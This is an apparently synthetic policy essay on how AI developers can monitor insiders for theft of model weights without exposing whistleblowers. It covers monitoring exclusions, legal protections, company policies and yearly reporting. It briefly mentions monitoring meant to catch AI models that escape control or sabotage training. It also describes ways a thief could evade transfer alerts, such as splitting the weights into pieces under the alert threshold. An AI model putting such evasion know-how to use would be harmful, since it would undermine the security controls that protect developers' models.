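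- The company prints the public address on posters and in the handbook, so nobody needs an internal link.
- Every monitoring tool uses the same list of excluded destinations, which includes the reporting line, the independent reviewer, regulators, legislators, whistleblower charities and law firms that act for employees.
- The exclusions also apply to desk-phone records, badge readers at the compliance office, and questions to internal AI tools about how to report a concern.

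The tools should discard the record of an excluded visit at the moment of collection. If they only hide it, an administrator can recover it. Even a count is dangerous, because an entry such as "user 4417: three excluded visits on Tuesday" is enough to mark that user as a probable whistleblower.

One outside provider may serve several channels at different web addresses. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, links to a whistleblower tool for contacting the European AI Office, which oversees the largest AI models in the EU. The tool appears to come from the same provider as OpenAI's line but has a different domain, so the list has to include both.

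Employees' own lawyers are harder to exclude. The company doesn't know who they are, and if it adds one small firm to the exclusion list in the middle of a dispute, the administrator will guess that somebody has hired it. It is better to load a public directory of employment lawyers all at once.

A thief could try to exploit the list by emailing stolen files to an accomplice at an excluded address. Besides the usual limits on moving model weights, the mail system can reject very large attachments sent to these addresses without recording the attempt.

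The reviewer can test the exclusions after each software update. A volunteer opens the reporting line from a company laptop, and the administrators then search all their logs for the visit. If they find it, the exclusion has failed.

### Sealing a message captured by accident

Some protected messages will get through anyway, such as an engineer's question to a colleague about whether to go to the regulator. At the FDA, contractors who came across scientists' emails to Congress simply put them in a report. An investigator needs a different procedure:

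1. He stops reading as soon as the recipient, subject or first lines show that the message raises a concern about the company, or asks for advice about raising one. He copies nothing and tells nobody.
2. He marks the message as sealed. The search tool locks the whole conversation, and the query log records that he sealed an item but not what it contained.
3. A lawyer who works for the independent reviewer reads the message within two working days. If it has nothing to do with a concern, she returns it. If it also contains evidence of a theft, she returns only that part.
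4. The rest goes into a separate store under the reviewer's key, and the program deletes its own copy.
5. The investigator signs a statement of what he saw. If he learned that the employee had complained, someone who doesn't know takes over the case.
6. The reviewer tells the employee what happened, at the latest when the case closes.

The lawyer's decision is hardest when the message has company secrets attached. Suppose an engineer sends a regulator a complaint and attaches a confidential description of how the company trains its models. The Center for AI Policy explains that the Defend Trade Secrets Act allows a whistleblower to disclose a trade secret to a lawyer or a government official, or under seal in a court complaint, but not to a competitor or the media. The attachment is therefore not evidence of theft, and the lawyer should keep it sealed. If the engineer also copied a rival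 company into the email, the lawyer should tell the investigator and return the attachment to them.

Telling the employee immediately would be fairer to an innocent person, but it would warn a guilty one while investigators are still collecting evidence. The reviewer could set a 90-day limit, after which she tells the employee unless the investigators convince her that a theft is still in progress.

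The same procedure should apply to personal phones. OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers to unlock theirs, which could have exposed messages to anyone, including a lawyer or a regulator. If an examination is justified at all, an outside lawyer should extract only the conversation described in the written grounds.

### Checks before a dismissal or demotion

The security team must not see the reviewer's confidential list of critics, so neither that team nor the personnel office can tell which cases to send her. The company should therefore send her every proposed adverse action that relies on monitoring data, including any lasting loss of access. She examines all the cases that involve people on her list and, as with searches, several others chosen at random.

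The investigator begins by tracing where the case came from. If it started with an automatic alert that would have fired for anyone doing the same thing, the employee's opinions probably played no part. The investigator should still check whether someone changed the alert rule shortly beforehand. A manager who knows that a critic moves about ten files a week could have the threshold lowered from 50 files to five, and the apparently neutral system would then flag the critic.

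If the case began because someone named the employee, the reviewer finds out who named her, what that person knew about her complaint, and when they learned it. No one she has accused should take part in deciding her punishment.

The reviewer then has an analyst search the pseudonymous logs for other people who did something similar over the past year, whether or not the company noticed at the time. Personnel records would not be enough, because a company that searched only its critics and dismissed every one it caught would have records of consistent punishment.

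The reviewer should decide within five working days. She can approve the proposed measure, reduce it to what other people received, or block it. The board committee can overrule her only in writing. During those five days, the company can still suspend the employee's access to an asset at risk.

### One critic, four colleagues and the same file

Suppose an engineer named Ines writes to a board committee on February 2 that her manager cut a safety test short. On February 16 she breaks the rules by emailing a spreadsheet of test results to her personal account to work on at home. On March 9 her manager tells the security team that he saw her send it. Because this is a first-hand report of a specific act, the approvers let an investigator check the transfer log, which confirms the report. The company proposes to dismiss her.

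The reviewer finds that four colleagues sent the same spreadsheet home that month.

| Employee | How the company found out | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | Her manager reported it after three weeks | Proposed dismissal |
| Pavel | He mentioned it to his manager | None |
| Ruth | She copied in a teammate by mistake | Informal reminder |
| Omar | The reviewer's search of the logs | None |
| Lena | The reviewer's search of the logs | None |

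The difference in treatment is suspicious but does not prove reprisal. If the company had picked one of the five at random, it would have had a 20 percent chance of picking Ines. If it dismissed only the critic in three separate cases, each with one critic among five offenders, the probability of that happening by chance would be 0.8 percent (0.2³). The reviewer should therefore keep her comparisons from earlier cases.

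The manager's timing is more telling. He watched Ines send the file on February 16 and did nothing. On March 6 a director asked him about her letter, and three days later he went to the security team.

The company might reply that Ines lied when the investigator asked her about the file. Dishonesty can justify a harsher penalty, but nobody had interviewed the other four, so they had no chance to lie. The reviewer could have someone ask all five the same question before she gives Ines's denial any weight.

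On these facts, she should block the dismissal and let the company give all five the same written reminder and require them to delete their copies. Dismissing all five would treat them equally but would not remove the reprisal. If nobody had been dismissed for such a transfer before Ines complained, her complaint would still be the likely reason for the harsher penalty, and her colleagues would know to blame her. If Ines had sent the spreadsheet to a rival, comparing her with the other four would no longer help her, because they had not done so.

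OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang over access to an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she wrote that she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. A reviewer could check how many other employees could still open mailboxes they no longer needed, and what happened to those who opened them. OpenAI says that all three researchers broke its policies more than once, so a fair comparison would also have to include their other alleged violations.

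### Who the law protects

In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the protection AI employees have when they report concerns depends on their job, according to Kodama and Chen. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing risk if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Other employees in the state are protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated a law or regulation.

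SB 53 helps that second group more than it first appears to. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so failing to follow it is illegal. A salesperson who learns that her company skipped a test promised in its framework can therefore report it with legal protection, though she probably wouldn't be protected if the company had never promised the test.

Legal protection also depends on who receives the report. Risk staff may take their reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague responsible for risk who can investigate. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI as saying that California law does not protect disclosures to private third parties or the press. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside AI safety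 groups. Nolan concluded, based on what was known in early October, that the three OpenAI researchers were unlikely to qualify legally as whistleblowers.

Bullock's position has a sound basis, since an outside group can lose a company's secrets or pass them on. But if an AI developer invites such groups to inspect it, an employee may reasonably believe she is allowed to speak frankly to them. This is another reason to give staff a written list of permitted topics.

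Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for risk staff. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative, lists further duties under SB 53. The company must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates, report to its officers and directors every quarter, and remind employees of their rights every year. If a company's security team can look up who visited the channel, it will be difficult for the company to argue that the channel is anonymous.

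The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give nationwide protection to reports of serious dangers. Senator Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, but AIWI reported in January 2026 that it was not yet law. Anyone relying on it should first check whether it has since passed.

Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the bill covers substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. It also covers security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. Employees could report these to the government or inside the company, but not to journalists or watchdog groups. Any contract in which an employee gives up these rights would be unenforceable.

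AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16* lists remedies including getting the job back, double back pay, compensation and legal costs. It describes the employee's rights as similar to those in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law against corporate fraud. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections because the laws might expose trade secrets, although Anthropic openly supported SB 53.

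The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Kodama and Chen wrote that employees with contracts under EU law would have enforceable protection starting in August 2026. According to OpenAI's appendix for EU countries, the directive also covers job applicants, former employees, contractors and people who help a whistleblower.

An employee in the EU may even have protection if she goes to the media or a civil society organisation. OpenAI lists three situations in which this may apply:

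- She has already reported the concern and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- She reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger.
- She reasonably believes that the authorities would expose her to retaliation, or that somebody would hide or destroy the evidence.

A researcher in Dublin might therefore have legal protection for warning an outside safety group, but a colleague in San Francisco might have none for sending the same message.

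### The contributing-factor test

A dismissed critic rarely has direct proof that her employer was retaliating. California's general whistleblower law and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act address this by splitting the burden of proof. The employee first has to show that her protected report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal, even if other reasons mattered more. The employer then has to meet a considerably higher standard, showing by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

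In the example, Ines could point to the director's question on March 6 and the manager's report three days later. If the published framework promised the full safety test, her letter to the committee should count as a protected report. The company would then have to explain convincingly why it would have dismissed her anyway, when four people who did the same thing kept their jobs.

The company's best argument would be that it dismisses everyone it catches making such a transfer, and that she was the only one it had caught. That may be true, but it caught her because her manager reported her, possibly because of her letter. A fair test should therefore exclude the letter and everything that followed from it. Without the letter, the manager would probably have said nothing, and the company would not have learned of the transfer. A court might still accept the company's argument, so the reviewer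 has good reason to trace how a case began before anyone is dismissed.

The EU directive is stricter with employers. Once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered a detriment, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove it had other, justified grounds.

Even an employee with a strong case may wait years for a result. US aviation workers have long had their own whistleblower law, but the Center for AI Policy reports that the government took nearly four years to investigate the complaint of John Barnett, who had raised concerns about Boeing. His deposition came another three years later, and he died while it was under way. An AI researcher who waited that long would return to a field that had changed a great deal, so a five-day check before dismissal could help her more than eventually winning in court.

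### Whether a search can be retaliation

If the company searches Ines's messages because she complained, finds nothing and takes no further action, it is unclear whether she has suffered retaliation. She still has her job and salary, and she may never learn of the search. US courts usually look for some material harm, so a claim based only on a secret search would probably be hard to win.

Employers can also make the practical argument that if every search of a critic counted as retaliation, employees could make themselves risky to investigate by filing a complaint.

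Searching an employee's messages after she raises a concern can give the company material for dismissing her later, and the prospect of such a search discourages others from speaking up. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes an adverse action "intended to discourage you or others from raising concerns" and singling someone out for negative treatment. An employee could reasonably argue that reading her messages because she complained meets that definition. The EU's whistleblower directive offers her more support, since it covers acts that may cause a whistleblower unjustified harm as well as those that already have.

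California law also forbids retaliation against someone because the employer believes she has disclosed information or may do so. If an executive searches for the person who wrote to a regulator and punishes the wrong employee, the company cannot defend itself by pointing out that she never wrote to anyone.

A company's rules can treat a search as retaliation if the company would not have made it had the employee not raised concerns, even if it takes no further action. The company can still make searches based on independent evidence, which answers the employers' objection. A reviewer can use the dates and reasons in the query log to tell the two kinds of search apart.

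### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise their staff

Most employees take a concern to their employer first, which is risky. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. About 75 percent of the commission's successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, but people who had done so accounted for 95 percent of documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups, so they allow only a rough comparison. If 75 percent of all whistleblowers reported internally first, they would face about six times the risk of retaliation that the others do (95/75 divided by 5/25). Employers can also retaliate more easily when they know who raised the concern.

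OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in 2024 and expanded it from three pages to 13 in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower one in December 2025, covering breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. According to AIWI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs by late January.

| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
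|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Anonymous channel | Integrity Line | NAVEX, an outside reporting tool |
| Recipient | The compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Conflicts of interest | A check before the company assigns a misconduct case | Reports about that officer go to the company's president |
| Checks on the system | None promised | Ongoing monitoring, with internal and external reviews |

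Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other channels for staff to raise safety concerns: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of the company's services and a general forum for suggesting improvements. The anonymous channel matters most to a critic who fears reprisal, but its reports go to the executive responsible for the policy she believes the company has broken. Sending complaints about him to the president helps, though a critic who blames both of them would need a route to the board.

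Under OpenAI's 2024 policy, reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the employee. Transformer criticised this conflict. Reports now go to the compliance team, which is an improvement, but AIWI still finds it unclear how independent that team is from the legal department, the personnel office and executives. AIWI also finds no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders and no commitment to the monthly and quarterly reports that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may do these things in practice without having written them into the policy.

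For someone worried about monitoring, the main weakness in OpenAI's policy is the role of security staff. Employees can report misconduct to the Global Security Investigations team, and security staff may also lead the resulting inquiry. OpenAI promises to confirm first that there is no conflict of interest, but the policy does not specify who checks. If the complaint concerns a search by the security team, someone outside that team should always do the check.

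The policy's list of misconduct also gives a company many grounds for a case against a critic. It includes media leaks, taking documents outside OpenAI's systems unless the law protects this, and using unapproved communication channels. Many employees will have sent a work message through the wrong app at some point, so the comparison with other staff is essential. The list also includes misuse of personnel data, so an employee can report an improper search as misconduct.

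Thirty to 45 days after an investigation closes, OpenAI may contact people who complained of retaliation or some other kinds of mistreatment to ask whether they have suffered any reprisal. The company could strengthen this follow-up by having the independent reviewer check the query log for searches about those people over the same period, since they may not know about the searches.

Anthropic's promise of external reviews is the stronger written commitment, although AIWI had no details of what the reviewers would measure. Neither policy necessarily gives employees rights they could enforce in court. AIWI warns that most US technology companies can dismiss employees at will, so an employee with a serious concern should see her own lawyer before reporting it.

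### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, the year after he wrote a memo about the company's weak security and shared it with board members. The company accused him of leaking information. He disputed this and said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal.

Aschenbrenner has also said that OpenAI reprimanded him for taking the memo to the board, and told him at his dismissal that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned. OpenAI has said that the security concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

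Both sides could be partly right. He may have shared something OpenAI considered confidential, and OpenAI may have punished him more severely because of the memo. If it did, the contributing-factor test would shift the burden of proof to the company, provided the law protected the memo.

In 2024 it was doubtful that the law protected his memo, because weak security at an AI company did not clearly break any law. California now requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights and to follow those practices, so an employee who warns superiors that the company is breaking them has better protection. The federal bill would go further by covering the kind of security weakness his memo described. Neither the California law nor the bill would protect the document he gave to outsiders.

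An independent reviewer could have resolved much of the disagreement in a few days by finding out when someone first searched for the document, whether that person knew about the memo, and how many other researchers had sent similar documents outside the company without losing their jobs.

### A spy who files a complaint

If a spy raises a safety concern as cover, the company can still investigate him on independent evidence, because whistleblower protection only forbids the company to punish him for the complaint.

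Suppose an engineer who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service reports a flaw in a safety test on Monday. On Thursday the monitoring software stops him from copying model weights to an unlisted machine. The alert would have fired for anyone, so the investigation proceeds as usual, and the reviewer finds no colleague who did the same and kept their job. His report delays his dismissal by at most five days, during which he has no access to the weights.

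In 2014, an FBI official said the bureau suspended an insider-threat investigation if its subject turned out to be a whistleblower. A company should not adopt this rule, because any spy who learned of it could stop an investigation by emailing a concern to the compliance team.

A suspect may also complain only after he realises he is under investigation. In that case, the investigators' dated page of written grounds protects the company, because a complaint made on Friday cannot have caused an investigation that began the previous Tuesday. The complaint could still influence the punishment, so the reviewer should compare his penalty with other people's as usual.

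An employee who steals from a developer may still be right that a safety test is flawed, so people who have no part in the theft case should examine the test. They should complete the review even if the employee has already gone to prison.

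## Publishing the monitoring policy and reporting on its use

A company should publish its monitoring rules and report every year on how it used them, withholding only the details that would help someone steal. An engineer deciding whether to write to a colleague about a skipped safety test can't watch the key holders or the reviewer at work, so safeguards the company hasn't told her about won't make her more willing to write.

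### What to publish and what to keep secret

| Subject | Publish | Keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | The kinds of asset the program protects and the harms it looks for | Names and locations of servers |
| Data | Every type of record, including chats with internal AI tools | Which rooms and machines have sensors |
| Alerts | The kinds of event that set one off | The amounts and times that set it off |
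| Forbidden uses | All of them | Nothing |
| Approval | Which posts approve a search, and who can overrule them | Who is on duty |
| Retention | The longest period for each type of record | Where the backups are |
| Cases | Yearly totals | Open cases |
| Reviewer | Her name, and how to reach her without company equipment | Who has contacted her |
| Remedies | What an employee can ask for, and how | Nothing |

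The developer has to publish the bans in full, because a ban with unpublished exceptions gives a critic no more confidence than no ban at all. The reviewer can see the items in the right-hand column, but staff and the public cannot. The reviewer should also decide what belongs in that column, since a security team deciding alone will tend to classify anything awkward as sensitive.

A company can publish part of its policy and still disclose very little. The security firm Trellix has put the cover and contents page of its insider risk policy online, marked "Company INTERNAL". The headings list financial considerations and personal conduct as risk indicators, but do not specify which conduct counts. None mentions forbidden uses, appeals or outside review. An employee who reads the contents page can tell that the company may be judging her private life, but not what limits apply.

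Remedies are easy to leave out, because a company writing a security policy is thinking about thieves. A workable text could be short:

> Anyone who works here, or has done so in the past three years, may ask the reviewer to check whether someone has searched their records improperly. She will answer within 30 days. If she finds an improper search, she will tell the person what the searcher opened and who received it. The company will delete every copy, reverse any decision that relied on the search and pay for any loss. She may delay this notice by up to 90 days if investigators show her that a theft is still in progress.

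A spy could use this procedure to find out whether he is under investigation. To prevent that, the reviewer gives the same answer, "I found no improper search", to people who haven't been searched and to people under proper investigation. An innocent employee who was properly searched will therefore get an incomplete answer at first, but she can learn of the search when her case closes.

### Whether publication helps a spy

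Publishing the wrong details would help a thief. Suppose a developer's model weights take up 600 gigabytes and it discloses in its policy that any transfer of 50 gigabytes or more sets off an alert. A thief could then avoid the alert by copying the weights in 13 pieces of at most 49 gigabytes each. If the developer discloses only that the software adds up transfers over time, the thief knows that splitting the files may not work, but not how slowly to copy them to avoid an alert.

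Similarly, a company can announce that it reviews the file transfers of everyone who leaves, but not disclose how many weeks back it looks. The reviewer can check that the period is the same for everyone.

Publishing the limits on reading messages is harder to justify, because a spy would learn that nobody will open his chats until other evidence points to him. But most of the loss in detection comes from having the rule rather than publishing it, because a program that reads messages only after an alert will miss the same conversations whether or not the spy knows. A spy who trusts the rule may even write more carelessly, leaving investigators more to read once a file transfer exposes him. A trained spy would probably have avoided the company's chat system anyway.

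Publishing retention periods can also help a thief. If he knows that the company keeps access logs for a year, he can wait 13 months before selling what he took. The company then loses some ability to investigate old cases, but it keeps its main defence, the alerts he has to get past on the day of the theft. If it considers a year too short for model weights, it can keep the logs of access to them for longer and publish that period.

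AI developers already publish facts that would interest a spy more than a list of forbidden searches. Anthropic states on its page of updates to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that in May 2025 it amended one of its security standards to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Anyone planning to recruit such an insider could learn from the page that the standard did not cover them. Anthropic presumably judged that describing its security accurately was worth the risk.

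The same page shows how to disclose a security measure without revealing details that would help someone evade it. In October 2024, Anthropic listed the security controls it planned, many of which were already in place. They included manual checks of access to model weights, regular sweeps of its premises for hidden recording devices, and decoys such as fake model weights, though Anthropic did not disclose where the decoys were.

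A decoy works better as a deterrent if people know it might exist. Suppose a storage system holds ten sets of model weights, three of them fake, and a thief who can't tell them apart opens four. His chance of avoiding all three fakes is one in six. Knowing about the decoys doesn't change those odds, but it gives him a reason to give up beforehand.

The hospital trial of warning emails gives some support for deterrence, but each employee in it received a personal message about something they had just done. A general policy on a website will probably deter thieves less, so the better argument for publishing it is its benefit to honest staff.

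### What five developers disclose

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of 12 AI companies. METR looked for nine elements, such as conditions for halting development, and found that 11 of the 12 policies covered the security of model weights. Limits on staff monitoring were not among the nine, which suggests the subject has had little attention. Several companies have since replaced the versions METR compared.

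Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) contains the most explicit plan for monitoring insiders. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are the current equivalents of the OpenAI framework discussed earlier.

| Company | What it discloses about insiders and monitoring |
|---|---|
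| OpenAI | Screening, training, monitoring for "anomalous activity", detailed logs of access to weights |
| Anthropic | Central records of all critical AI development, which AI will search for concerning behaviour by insiders |
| Google DeepMind | A security level, 2+, that adds measures against insider threats |
| Meta | Controls to protect weights from "internal and external threat actors" |
| xAI | A yearly review of the attackers it defends against, insiders included; real-time monitoring for unauthorised transfers |

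In these documents, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI do not name any prohibited uses of staff data. They also don't say who approves a search of an employee's records, how long they keep those records or how many employees they investigate in a year. They may tell their staff some of this in handbooks or contracts, but outsiders, including people deciding whether to take a job there, can't check that.

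Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, introduced the new security level. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes it but calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

Anthropic wants to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state by January 1, 2027. It will gather records of its critical development work in one place and use AI to search them for signs of theft, sabotage and manipulated training, whether by people or by AI models. This is a sensible response to the threat from models, which can act far faster than people can read. But the archive would also be the most powerful tool for finding critics that any of the five describes, and the roadmap does not define the "concerning behavior" that the AI will search for.

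Anthropic could address most of the worry with four additions, none of which would reveal to a thief where the detectors are. It could state whether "critical AI development activities" include conversations or only code, data and training runs. It could list the kinds of behaviour that count as concerning and explicitly exclude criticism of the company. It could also explain who sees an employee's name when the AI flags something, and give staff a reviewer to complain to.

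Anthropic gives its unredacted roadmap to all its full-time employees, its board, and the trust that helps oversee the company. A company can likewise give its staff more detail about monitoring than it gives the public. It should give contractors the same detail, because the program monitors them too. Anthropic also keeps a dated list of changes to its goals, with reasons, including any goals it has postponed or dropped. A similar list in a monitoring policy would let staff notice when the company adds a data source.

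Meta promises that the safety reports it publishes with new models will explain their redactions, as far as it can without creating undue risk, and give an overview of how it protects weights against internal threats. It is also considering systems to analyse how people inside the company use its most advanced models. These systems are meant to detect models that escape human control, but they would also record what employees ask. Meta has published no rule on who may read those questions, and under its planned whistleblowing protocol every report would reach the Chief AI Officer.

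xAI's monitoring for unauthorised transfers poses little risk to critics. The company also lists "public comments from the X platform" among the channels through which it may learn of a safety incident. An employee who posts a warning there could help xAI find a dangerous fault. The framework has no rule to stop anyone from passing her post to the people who investigate leaks.

Job adverts can reveal more than the frameworks do. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator*, an advert reposted on a job board, describes an Insider Risk Team and asks for expertise in both human and technical investigations. Foreign intelligence services can read such adverts too, so a company that has already advertised for investigators reveals little more by publishing the rules they must follow.

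### What the law requires a company to publish

The safety frameworks that California (under SB 53) and Illinois require are about catastrophic risks, so a company can publish one without disclosing how it handles its employees' messages.

If a company wants to go further, the document it chooses affects how tightly a statement about monitoring binds it. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as the framework that California requires and as its public summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If OpenAI wrote limits on staff monitoring into that text, they would have some legal force, as they would in Illinois. Anthropic deals with SB 53, the California law, in separate documents. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the goals in the company's roadmap as "not hard commitments".

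In Europe, the GDPR requires employers to tell staff what data they collect about them and why. The UK's Information Commissioner expects employers to use the least intrusive means of monitoring, but staff can hardly argue that a less intrusive method exists if they don't know which one the company uses.

But telling people about monitoring doesn't limit it, as the FDA's log-on warning showed. A notice that "the company may monitor all activity on its systems" can be accurate and still give a critic nothing to rely on. She needs to know what the company has promised not to do and who will check that it keeps those promises.

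### Finding out whether staff have gone quiet

Employees may not believe a company's monitoring rules, even if the rules are good and published. Studies of performance monitoring, such as software that counts keystrokes or times calls, may not apply well to insider-threat monitoring. They can show whether people work faster or feel more stressed when a manager measures their output, but an AI developer needs to know whether a researcher who has found a fault will put it in writing. Findings about trust probably carry over better than findings about output, because both kinds of monitoring can make people feel their employer suspects them.

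The company can test whether explaining its monitoring rules changes employees' willingness to raise safety concerns. It has an outside pollster choose 800 employees at random and sends half of them a plain explanation of the rules two weeks before everyone else. The pollster then asks all 800, "If you thought a safety test had been cut short, would you say so in a company chat channel?"

Suppose that 61 percent of those who received the explanation answer yes, against 52 percent of the others, a difference of nine percentage points. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the true effect probably lies between two and 16 points. This comparison is more informative than surveys before and after publication because events such as the dismissal of a well-known critic would affect both groups.

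Surveying more people won't fix the survey's weaknesses. People may describe themselves as braver than they are, and those who trust the company least may not reply at all. If the response rate is much lower in the safety teams than elsewhere, the company should treat that as a finding. The pollster must collect the answers outside the company's systems and give management only totals.

This experiment measures only the effect of explaining the rules. To measure the effect of the monitoring itself, the company could add a new data source in randomly chosen offices a few months before the rest, and ask the same question in all of them. It would need many offices, because with only a few, one unpopular manager might skew the result.

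Counting the concerns that employees raise is a poor substitute, because a drop from 60 to 35 in a year could mean either that the company has become safer or that employees have become afraid to raise them.

### A model yearly report

The policy sets out what the program may do. The reviewer, not the security team, should write the yearly report on the program's activities. The company may ask her to remove details of open cases, but she should mark each omission and give the reason.

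The following invented figures are for a company with about 5,000 staff. Each request to name or search someone concerns a different person. The reviewer adds that people on her confidential list of critics make up about 4 percent of staff in both years.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about registered assets | 620 | 640 |
| Requests to name the person behind an alert | 36 | 38 |
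| Requests to search a person already named | 14 | 41 |
| Requests refused | 7 | 5 |
| People whose records investigators searched | 43 | 74 |
| People whose messages investigators read | 12 | 39 |
| Leak investigations requested | 9 | 16 |
| Leak investigations approved | 3 | 12 |
| People found to have stolen assets or tried to | Fewer than 5 | Fewer than 5 |
| People searched who had raised concerns | Fewer than 5 | 12 |

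In year 1, the program appears to have concentrated on assets. Investigators asked for a name after about 6 percent of alerts, so most employees who triggered an alert stayed anonymous. The approvers refused 14 percent of requests. They also turned down two-thirds of the proposed leak investigations, presumably because the stories revealed no registered asset.

The second year's figures should alarm the board, because the program has shifted from monitoring files to monitoring people and has caught no more than a handful of thieves. The number of alerts hardly changed, but requests that began with a person's name almost tripled. The approvers refused only 6 percent of requests and allowed three-quarters of the leak investigations. Investigators read the messages of more than half the people they searched, up from 28 percent the year before.

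The last row is the most serious. If critics were no more likely than anyone else to be searched, about three of the 74 people would have been on the reviewer's list, and the chance of finding 12 or more would be less than one in 10,000.

That calculation assumes the cases are independent, and there may be an innocent explanation. Ten members of one safety team might have signed an open letter and later copied the same dataset to the wrong machine. The rise in named cases might also have followed a campaign that encouraged staff to report suspicious acts. The reviewer should explain any large change in a few sentences. Readers can't tell from the table alone whether management is targeting its critics, but they will know what to ask the board.

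The table is also reliable only if the log hasn't been falsified, so the reviewer should print the log's latest fingerprint in the report. Monitoring is abused through the requests people make, so a company that publishes only the number of automated alerts tells its staff almost nothing about abuse.

Anthropic could publish figures on searches of employees in the Risk Reports it issues about its models. It already plans to use these reports to cover the status of its "eyes on everything" work and any noteworthy findings, and to have at least one disinterested outside expert review them. The plan doesn't include these figures, but the company could add them without setting up a new process. The policy also recommends that, across the industry, controls on the misuse of powerful models apply to everyone up to the chief executive. A yearly report could apply the same principle by including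 searches that executives requested.

### Reporting small numbers without exposing anyone

If one employee lost her job after a security case and the report records one dismissal of someone who had raised concerns, everyone who knew her learns that she complained. The usual protection is to replace any count of people below five with "fewer than 5", but that isn't enough by itself.

A reader may be able to recover the hidden number by subtraction. Suppose the report for Year 2 divides the 74 people into 51 with no finding, 20 with a minor breach and "fewer than 5" with a theft. A reader can work out that three people committed theft, since 74 − 51 − 20 = 3. The reviewer can avoid this by combining the last two groups into "23 with some breach".

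Overlapping totals leak information in the same way. If the report gives seven cases for Years 1 to 3 and nine for Years 2 to 4, then Year 4 had two more cases than Year 1, and anyone who knows the Year 1 figure can work out the figure for Year 4. It is safer to publish one total for Years 1 to 3 and the next for Years 4 to 6.

Larger counts can also expose people when everyone in a group has something in common. For example, a published report might state that six employees were dismissed after security cases and that all six had raised concerns. Neither number is below five, but colleagues who know who left would learn that each of the six had complained, including those who did so in confidence. The reviewer should give the exact figures to the board committee and the regulator, but state publicly only that critics were dismissed more often than their share of the staff would suggest.

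Breaking figures down by team is rarely worth the risk of identifying individuals at an AI developer, where a team may have eight members. Readers therefore have to rely on the reviewer's judgement about whether safety researchers fare worse than other staff, which is another reason why it matters who appoints the reviewer.

A company could also abuse these protections by reporting "fewer than 5" improper searches every year. Nobody outside could then tell whether the program had made none in three years or 12. The rule should therefore cover only counts of people the program searched. The reviewer should publish the exact number of improper searches, unlogged searches and false emergencies, even if it is one, because these are the program's own failures.
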